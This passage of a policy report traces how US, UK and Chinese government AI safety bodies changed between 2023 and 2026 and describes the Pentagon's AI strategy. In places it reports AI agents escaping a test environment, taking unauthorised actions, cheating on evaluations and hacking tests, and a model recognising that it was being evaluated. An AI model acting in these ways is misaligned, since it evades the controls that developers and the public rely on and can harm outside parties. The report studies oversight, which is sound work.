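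Safety work did best in both programmes when it also served the military mission. A submarine that sinks by accident cannot fight, and a bomb that explodes on its own runway harms its own side. For the same reason, a state would probably fund AI research that keeps models obedient to its officials and out of the hands of hackers. It would have less reason to welcome evidence that a model already in service is unsafe. Peurifoy brought the government similar evidence about nuclear weapons already in service in 1974.

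## The US government's AI testing centre, 2023 to 2026

The US government has had a small office for testing advanced AI models since November 2023. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. It opened as a safety institute and, under President Trump, took on work meant to help the United States compete with China, so it is one of the closest real parallels to the feared mission drift. However, the centre has never built AI models, so it could not drop safety research to make more powerful ones. It could drift only by looking for different dangers, testing for a different purpose, or telling fewer people what it found.

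### The AI Safety Institute

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute at President Biden's direction, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). The department wanted it to develop standards for testing the safety and security of AI models, and to help researchers study new risks and known harms. Elizabeth Kelly became its director in February 2024. *US AI Safety Institute*, an online reference page from the EA Crux Project, puts the institute's first budget at $10 million and its consortium at more than 280 organisations by December 2024.

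The institute had no power over AI companies. Leading developers had voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow government guidelines on testing, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published joint test results for one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, though either company could have refused to take part.

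### The first renaming

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. He complained that censorship and regulation had been used under the guise of national security, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute's standards were voluntary, so they had not legally limited anyone, though companies can feel pressure to follow voluntary standards.

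The centre's tasks changed along with its name. NIST's web page for the renamed centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the current tasks. The centre is the industry's main contact in government for testing, and it looks for "demonstrable risks" such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. It also has to compare American models with those of adversaries, follow international competition in AI, argue against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and help ensure US "dominance" of international standards.

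A focus on demonstrable risks favours dangers that a tester can show today, such as a model writing working attack code, over alignment problems, which are much harder to demonstrate. NIST's list includes backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' models, though American models could hide bad behaviour too.

This mix of testing and promotion resembles the dual mandate of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), although Congress wrote the AEC's duties into law and the centre's come from the Commerce Department. By March 2026 promotion took up much of the centre's summary of its own work. In a presentation that month, NIST (2026) gave it five focus areas:

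- spreading AI through the US economy
- encouraging other countries to adopt American AI
- tracking competition between the United States and China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

Testing American models for dangerous abilities could fall under secure deployment, but none of the five areas mentions it directly. A single slide is weak evidence of how the staff spent their time. Lutnick had also announced the new direction publicly, so the 2025 shift was mostly an open change of policy, which does not count as mission drift.

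### Testing under the new name

The centre kept testing models and publishing results under Trump, although many people had expected early in his term that it would switch from AI safety to speeding up AI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). It evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, most recently DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It also worked on the quality of tests. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked the public to comment on draft methods for making automated benchmark tests valid and repeatable, and the centre wrote on its research blog about how AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) cheat on evaluations.

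On May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, bringing the number of developers working with the centre, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to five. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, the centre would test the three companies' models in classified settings and study versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. Such versions are useful because when an ordinary model refuses to help with a cyberattack, a tester learns only that the safeguard worked once, not what the model could do if someone got round it.

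The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) counts more than 40 evaluations by early June and describes them as a public record. Some were probably not public, because the centre also tests unreleased models. In the spring of 2026 it had access to more developers than ever, and its work on methods was directly useful to safety researchers. Until then, its new purpose had changed which models it studied but had not obviously made its tests worse.

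In November 2026 the centre was still receiving the same $10 million a year as in 2024, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The Associated Press calls it "tiny" and reports that staff have left.

### The removal of Collin Burns and the resignation of Chris Fall

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a respected AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became the centre's director. The White House removed him after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, which had been in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

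Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, succeeded Burns. He resigned in July after three months, leaving federal AI testing without a permanent head, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, the Commerce Department gave no reason for the resignation. The department made Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, acting head of the centre while he continued as director of NIST. The centre still had no permanent director by early December.

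Losing two directors in one spring and summer would disrupt any small office. It also matters for the centre's independence, because an acting director with another, larger job may have less time to defend the centre in disputes with the White House.

### Executive Order 14409

In May 2026 the White House became more interested in testing models before release, but it gave most of the new responsibility to other agencies. On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack.

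The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets out a process with four main steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, create a classified set of tests for models' hacking abilities.
2. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".
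3. Developers of those models can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the models with other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developers choose the partners who get early access, so that those partners can strengthen their defences.

Trump's order does not mention the testing centre. The agencies in charge only have to consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director. The order rules out any mandatory licence for new models. Its classified tests cover only hacking, not biological weapons or alignment.

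The order is unclear about who decides whether to share test results. It tells the agencies to share them with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director. That could mean the decision to share results or the decision that a model is a covered frontier model. The second reading fits the wording of the order's whole paragraph better, but the first would let the head of an intelligence agency decide what outside researchers learn. Neither reading would stop the centre from publishing its own unclassified evaluations.

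### The halt to publication

A week later, on June 9, the *Wall Street Journal* cited unnamed sources who said officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes this as part of a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much of the work the public sees. In May, the Commerce Department had removed a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation.

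The halt was only partial. NIST's page for the centre includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, a week after the reported order. In July the centre and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In their tests, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The tests showed little about how often such attempts would succeed, but this is the kind of cyber result that officials might have wanted to keep secret.

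The centre also continued to publish general guidance. On October 16 it issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) with two security agencies. The guidance covers what the agencies call control incidents, in which an AI agent takes significant actions nobody told it to take and breaks the limits its operator has set. It advises developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit weak points in their surroundings, and therefore to give each agent only the access it needs, restrict its internet connection, and have a quick way to shut it down. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls this the first government effort to give developers such advice about AI agents.

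This was useful safety work, and closer to alignment than most of the centre's listed tasks. It also responded to real incidents. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing, and that about half of these affected someone outside the company. The article is by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, who objects that the guidance is mainly for AI developers and offers little to the organisations their agents break into. The guidance also excludes cases in which an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, though ordinary cybersecurity advice covers some of those.

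The practices are voluntary. There is also still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, told the Associated Press. Older tests check only the result, so an agent that books the right flight passes even if it makes a serious mistake along the way.

By December, NIST was also asking for comments on the centre's draft methods for measuring uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. The Associated Press therefore overstates the change when it reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research. The centre still tells developers how to test and contain their models, but it has largely stopped telling the public how particular models performed. Outsiders need that information to judge whether a company's safeguards work. One of the ten practices in the October guidance is for developers to share information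 about incidents publicly, but the centre apparently can no longer publish most of its own test results.

### Two letters from Congress

On June 30 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre publish again "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He supported the government's efforts to protect its computer systems and praised the NSA's expertise. He read the executive order as giving the NSA's director control over the sharing of results.

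Budd's main argument was about competition with China. He wrote that the centre's research had shown businesses the security flaws in DeepSeek's models, so they could avoid unsafe Chinese products. Open findings also help American developers and researchers improve their own work. He did not argue that the public has a right to know whether American models are dangerous.

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on a House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on August 13 (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He complained that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration itself had told the centre, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, to study this and publish evaluations "as appropriate". Khanna also pointed out that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment onto the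 open internet in August, while the centre had no permanent director. He asked why the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall, although elsewhere in the letter he wrote that Fall had resigned.

Both legislators used rivalry with China as a reason for more openness, which complicates the claim that rivalry leads to secrecy. However, their arguments work best for publishing findings about Chinese models. A finding that an American model has weak safeguards would also help the public, but an appeal to American leadership is a poor argument for publishing it.

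### "Super Intelligence" and the White House

On September 29 Trump signed a second order, which told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The new term has the same legal meaning as the old one for now, according to the order's text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*, which gives the order's number as 14434, reports that military guidance leaves security and responsible-use rules unchanged. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Unlike the 2025 renaming, this one was cosmetic, since the centre's mission statement changed only in terminology, as a comparison with the older wording in Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* confirms.

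Trump next changed who was in charge of AI policy. On October 4 he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Its other purpose, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the force. The other leaders Trump named come from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and none is from the Commerce Department.

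Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. But the force must also review the risks of AI, examine how companies report hacks and other incidents, and recommend better ways for the government to respond. Its report is due within 120 days, around early February 2027.

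Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House AI task force, put winning first in an October interview but said the United States should win "responsibly". MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* quotes him as saying that the government would not just wait for companies to report that they had done their safety work, and that officials might check their claims independently. He opposed a general slowdown because rival countries would keep going. If the report recommends independent government checks, the testing centre would be an obvious office to do them, though it would need far more money.

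On October 12 CNA carried a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A Commerce Department official said Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal. Budd had therefore sent his letter to officials who already shared control of the centre.

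A White House official explained the move by saying that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders should be closer to the people making decisions about AI. By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Closeness to the president could make the centre more effective. Transformer argues that the American system for vetting models has little influence over outcomes, and a test result can stop a dangerous release only if someone with power acts on it. Some people who commented on the move also expected it to bring more prominence and perhaps more funding, but there was no sign of extra money by November.

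Critics told the Associated Press that officials might change or soften findings to suit the technology industry. The White House receives the centre's results and also wants American companies to stay ahead, so it has a reason to play down bad news about them. An informal arrangement makes the problem worse, because Congress and the public cannot easily find out who asked for a change.

### Why the centre changed

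The table compares three periods. The third begins with the reported halt on June 9, 2026, because the halt changed the centre's public work more than its second renaming did.

| | Safety Institute, 2023 to 2025 | CAISI, before the halt | After the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Standards and tests for safe AI | Security testing, help for industry and US leadership | The same |
| Head | Elizabeth Kelly from 2024 | Burns, then Fall, in 2026 | Fall until July, then Raman as acting director |
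| Published results on models | Joint tests of American models | Evaluations of Chinese models | Some assessments of Chinese models |
| Other public work | Testing standards | Test methods | Guidance on agents and draft test methods |

Rivalry with China clearly shaped the tasks of 2025, which include comparing the two countries' models and securing American dominance of standards. It explains the halt less well, because officials who cared only about beating China would have had good reason to keep publicising flaws in Chinese models, and to give the centre a stable director and a bigger budget. Rivalry might still explain why results on American models stay secret, since China could learn from them how capable those models are or where to attack them.

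Deference to American companies would produce almost the same pattern, since bad results can embarrass a company and drive away its customers. Industry influenced the June order. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that companies had argued that a longer review period would delay their products. But they did not want to get rid of the centre. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, called it the right home for testing when welcoming the May agreements, and OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Companies can reasonably want a capable government tester and still prefer that it keep its results private.

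Hostility to regulation was probably the main reason for the first renaming. Lutnick said so almost directly, and the ban on licences in Executive Order 14409 comes from the same view. This hostility explains the events of 2026 less convincingly, because the administration was then taking a more active role in testing. Distrust of Anthropic is the most likely reason for Burns's removal, but Fall had no connection to the company, and a general halt to publication would affect every company's models.

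Some cyber findings were also dangerous, which gives the NSA good reason to classify attack methods. But the centre and its British counterpart still published a general result for Kimi K3. The danger also cannot explain why the centre reportedly stopped publishing results on Chinese propaganda, since those results would not help a hacker, reveal American secrets or embarrass an American company.

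A struggle for control inside the government fits this oddity better. An office with no permanent director and two White House officials sharing its management could easily stop publishing because nobody was willing to approve a report. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) makes a related criticism, blaming weakened agencies and contradictory attitudes to regulation as well as outside interests. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, told the Associated Press that putting intelligence and defence officials in charge makes model safety look like a matter for secrecy, which he thinks overshadows harms to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

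The length of the halt is the best evidence of mission drift. In June officials reportedly described it as a pause while the government put the executive order into effect. The order gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to set up the new tests. In November the Associated Press found that the centre was still not publishing its safety research, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about it. Wartime officials had likewise found it easier to impose secrecy on a patent than to lift it. Nobody announced that the centre would permanently stop telling the public how models performed, but the pause had lasted long enough to have much the same effect.

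## State AI safety bodies in Britain and China

Britain and the United States announced the first two government AI safety institutes in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park. In 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. The US body later stopped publishing most of its test results on models, but the UK institute kept publishing and began to fund alignment research around the world. China launched a counterpart in February 2025, though it is a network of existing organisations and does no testing itself.

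### From safety to security in Britain

The UK institute's original concerns included chemical and biological weapons and people losing control of a superintelligent system, as Meyer recalled in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (2025). On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the renamed institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

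Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with a new team and a list of excluded subjects. The announcement did not mention loss of control, but ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He added that his department would deal with bias through other programmes and that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country.

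Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said the British government seemed to be turning from safety towards national security (UKAuthority, *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*). AI Now (2025), an American research group, objected to the AI Security Institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, on the grounds that using frontier models for defence creates its own security risks.

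The critics were right that the remit had narrowed, and people harmed by biased AI systems lost a possible investigator. But Kyle announced the change openly and explained it to Parliament, so it was a policy decision rather than mission drift. The institute also kept researching whether AI systems will obey their developers.

### The Alignment Project

In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research outside government. The fund started with more than £15 million from public bodies, charities and companies, and offered researchers grants of up to £1 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Amazon also promised up to £5 million in computing credits. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, warned that misaligned systems could act "in ways beyond our ability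 to control".

By February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and others had joined, and the fund had grown to £27 million. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and chose 60 projects. These are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. About one application in 13 succeeded, and the average grant was roughly £450,000.

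The institute picked out three projects to show the range:

- LawZero, a non-profit organisation, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems, including what a system should remember and what it should forget.
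- Two Stanford researchers are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could help developers predict what kind of model they will get.

None of the three is about stopping criminals or foreign enemies, so the fund supports more than security work. It is too early to judge the research by its results.

In February 2026 the government and the AI Security Institute both announced that a second round of *The Alignment Project* would open that summer. The institute later posted an undated notice on the project's website saying that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. It gave no reason, but said it expected to offer other academic grants. Little will have changed if those grants fund alignment work. Otherwise, Britain's largest public effort on alignment will have ended after a single round, without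 any announced decision to make alignment a lower priority. That would look more like mission drift than the institute's renaming did, although one missing round does not establish a lasting shift.

### Tests, money and staff

The institute has continued to publish unwelcome findings about leading models. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, the institute reported in July 2026 that every frontier model it had tested had tried to cheat on its hacking tests. It also estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones.

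On December 1 the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), which reported that the two OpenAI models broke into its most difficult simulated company network in every completed run. The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), another of the institute's December reports, concerned alignment more directly. It found that in 96 per cent of cases an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which makes its good behaviour in such tests less reassuring.

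The institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. DSIT, the science and technology department that then ran it, planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. Mint's *AI oversight* calls the institute the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced AI.

In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, twice its planned annual budget, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The money is for testing new systems, research and technical standards. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the decision to growing concern after OpenAI and Anthropic models were involved in security incidents during testing. The technology industry's trade body, techUK, had asked for more money for the institute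 before the budget, according to its *Budget Bytes* (2026). The government also set aside £40 million for a separate unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work. Sovereign AI, the unit that invests in British AI companies, went to a new business department. These changes partly separate testing AI from promoting it. The separation is weaker than the one Congress made when it split the Atomic Energy Commission, because one minister, Kanishka Narayan, has responsibilities in both departments.

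### Why the security label did not end alignment research

British ministers treated a misaligned model as a security threat, accepting that a model might be dangerous even with no criminal or foreign government behind it. Alignment research therefore fitted the institute's new name as well as its old one. The US centre's focus on "demonstrable risks" left less room for such research.

Britain also has less to lose when its institute finds a fault in an AI model. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, and no British-owned developer competes with OpenAI or Anthropic. Finding a fault in an American or Chinese model therefore does not embarrass a national champion or give away a British lead. Britain would hardly count as a competitor in the race models, so it has little reason to trade safety for speed. This could change if Sovereign AI's investments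 succeed and Britain acquires a leading company of its own.

Ministers also had an economic motive. They want businesses and public services to use AI, and Narayan described lack of trust as one of the biggest barriers to adoption. This argument helps alignment research get funding, but it is a weak basis for a testing body because an alarming result can lower trust even when it is correct.

The institute's main weakness is its dependence on the companies it tests. A minister told Parliament in February 2025 that its work was rooted in partnerships with frontier developers (Parallel Parliament, 2025), and the institute advertises its "priority access to top models" to recruits. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, about a fifth, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also contributed. On the day it renamed the institute, the government also announced an agreement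 with Anthropic to explore using the company's models in public services. More recently, OpenAI and Anthropic offered a new government biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

A company that disliked the institute's findings could therefore withdraw money or access. The December reports concern models from two of the institute's funders, which suggests that this risk has not silenced it, but readers cannot tell from them whether it has withheld other findings. The fund also has a more ordinary conflict of interest, because LawZero's founder, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sits on the project's advisory board. The institute says, however, that expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

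The institute does not need a company's permission to test an open-weight model. Most of the leading open-weight models come from China.

### How Beijing steers private laboratories

Companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and ByteDance build most of China's best-known models. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) describes the official aim as an "enterprise-led, market-driven" system. The state steers these companies through rules, technical standards and personal contact with political leaders. For example, soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping.

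The rules can change products quickly. In July 2026 platforms hosting chatbots with more than 100,000 monthly users had to start submitting security assessments to the internet regulator. Before the deadline, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent stopped letting users create their own chatbot characters, AI Under Heaven reports. But on frontier risks, Beijing has mostly preferred guidance to law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that the regulator keeps its influence through TC260, a technical standards committee that regularly updates a national AI safety framework.

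The second version of this framework, from 2025, acknowledged that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones. It proposed only to "strengthen" the assessment of flaws that spread from such models, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls unsatisfying. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have also signed safety commitments through an industry alliance guided by a government ministry.

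Chinese officials say their overall aim is to coordinate development and security. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the Chinese government never had to choose between the two words, as Kyle did when he renamed Britain's institute. The balance between development and security has shifted with the economy. In 2023 the government softened its draft rules on generative AI and called for equal emphasis on both, when it wanted growth after the COVID-19 lockdowns.

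*Anquan* also covers political control. The 2023 rules require companies to assess their models mainly to prevent politically sensitive output, and HRIC (2026), a human rights group, cites research showing that political requirements have increasingly entered the technical standards for generative AI. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's political goals seriously constrain companies and scientists, and that parts of the Party's idea of safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. A Chinese company that reports extensive safety testing may therefore have spent much of that effort on censorship.

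### The China AI Safety and Development Association

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is the most detailed public account of China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. A small group of well-connected experts pushed for the institute after the Bletchley summit. They included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, became its public champion. Some of them were openly worried about catastrophe. Yao told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

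Groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become the national institute, and some set up websites that claimed the title. The association that emerged in February 2025, at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris, is a network of existing institutions, which avoided the need to choose between them. Tsinghua University in Beijing is at its centre and provides its address and telephone number.

The association represents China in international discussions of AI risk and advises the government. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference, China's main AI gathering, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. It does not test models. In June 2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website was only in English.

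Fu has said that the association had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which part of the government provided it. Some members are state bodies, including two under the industry ministry. One of these, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little background in AI safety and may be there to represent industry. The association is probably best described as a state-approved coalition, not a state agency. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to gain a place in global discussions.

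The association also had two purposes from the beginning, safety and development, so a later shift toward development would be hard to call mission drift. Its English name puts safety first, while its Chinese name puts development first. It does no research of its own, so it has no safety work whose quality could decline. It may have gained staff or duties since Singer and colleagues described it.

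### Chinese safety testing and research

Other Chinese organisations do the testing, including several of the association's members.

| Organisation | Relation to the state | Safety work |
|---|---|---|
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank inside the industry ministry | Tests models and runs safety assessments for companies |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Government-backed research centre | Evaluates models and has worked with Singapore on red-teaming |
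| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed research centre | Evaluates models; its director leads a national group on AI safety standards |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Works like a safety institute for the city of Beijing | Appears to evaluate Chinese models |
| Concordia AI | Outside organisation in Beijing | Monitors the risks of frontier models |

Some of these tests resemble British and American ones, such as checking whether a model will help someone make dangerous chemicals. Others are quite different. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* reports that in 2024 CAICT's test platform covered gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality". In 2026 CAICT invited companies to register for a new set of safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A company that expects a bad result can decline such an invitation.

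State-affiliated researchers have published some unflattering findings. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes tests by a major state-affiliated think tank in which most coding models lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The same think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term. University scientists have studied the risk in more depth, publishing surveys of alignment methods and papers on AI deception.

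Chinese officials paid more attention to frontier risks in 2026. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, became chair of the TC260 group on AI safety standards and called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. His vice-chairs include officials from a police research institute and a state centre for testing information security, so the group has strong links to the security services. *AI Safety in China* also reported that in autumn the regulator raised concerns about loss of control and biological risks, TC260 issued a third version of its framework, ByteDance created a safety department, and the developer of GLM-5.3 released that model in stages.

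It is hard to tell how much these steps have improved safety. Early in 2026, Concordia AI's monitoring of frontier models found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. By August, its measures of risk had risen severalfold. Transformer asserts that Chinese companies have much worse safety practices than American ones. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 supports this for one model. Much of the English-language evidence comes from Concordia AI, which is knowledgeable but hosts safety forums and wants the field to grow. Outsiders know very little about how many people the companies employ on safety, or whether those people can delay a release.

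### Whether Beijing is racing to superintelligence

The case that China is racing rests mostly on what its companies can build. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report that treats Chinese AI as a serious threat to US national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models. In comments to investors that leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a frontier model. Chinese leaders also press for rapid progress and independence from foreign chips.

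None of this shows that the government has made superintelligence its goal. Huawei could offer Liang only 16,000 chips, 8 per cent of what he wanted, and he expected the shortage to last at least three years. A state determined above all to reach superintelligence first might have concentrated its scarce chips in one project, but Huawei has to divide its output among all the country's AI companies. At the World AI Conference that month, many companies seemed more concerned with making AI cheaper to run than with building the most powerful models, according to Sixth Tone. Official plans also emphasise spreading AI through factories, hospitals and public services.

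Chinese companies also give away many of their best models, which they would be unlikely to do if they were trying to protect a decisive lead. Xi reaffirmed his support for open-source AI in July 2026. Beijing has since introduced export controls on AI, but Concordia AI does not expect them to end open-weight releases. Before the controls appeared, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies thought such restrictions might reflect fear of leaking technology as much as worry about alignment. The American restriction of Fable 5 had a similar mix of motives.

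In his speech at the conference, Xi gave his first known public warning about losing control of AI, according to specialists in DigiChina's *Forum*. Arcesati doubted that he meant alignment in the sense safety researchers use, since the party also uses "control" to mean political control and reliance on domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, said Chinese officials had treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while China's models lagged, and were paying more attention now that the models had nearly caught up.

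This is the opposite of what the basic race model predicts for a close race. It better fits the model by Stafford and colleagues, in which a state that catches up has less reason to gamble. But both models describe states' actions, and so far the change in China is mainly in its leaders' statements. Lu notes that Beijing still imposes only modest requirements on AI models.

The evidence is thinnest on secret and military work. Nobody outside the Chinese government can rule out a classified programme, because public speeches and open-weight models wouldn't show whether one exists. Altman's 2017 warning is a reason to be equally careful about confident claims that one does.

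## The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy and the Genesis Mission

The US government mostly buys, tests or restricts AI that private companies build, but it also directs two large AI programmes. The Pentagon's programme puts commercial AI models into weapons, intelligence work and offices. The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission uses AI to speed up scientific research. Companies still build the frontier models, so neither programme is a full national project, but both are good evidence of what the government wants from AI when it sets the goals.

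### The January 2026 strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the AI strategy of the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, in a memorandum on January 9, 2026. He describes military AI as a race that will last for the foreseeable future and concludes that "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). Seven "pace-setting projects" are meant to set an example for everyone else.

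| Project | Aim |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Have combat units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target |
| Ender's Foundry | Improve combat simulations that use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Replace fixed forms of deterrence with "dynamic pressure", which the memorandum does not explain |
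| GenAI.mil | Give leading AI models to three million military and civilian staff |
| Enterprise Agents | Develop agents for office work |

Project leaders must show their progress every month to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research. The department's chief digital and AI office measures how quickly each project puts new tools into use, and ranks other AI efforts by speed and impact. The Pentagon wants new models in service within 30 days of their public release, and this is a main criterion for choosing suppliers. Later funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their missions.

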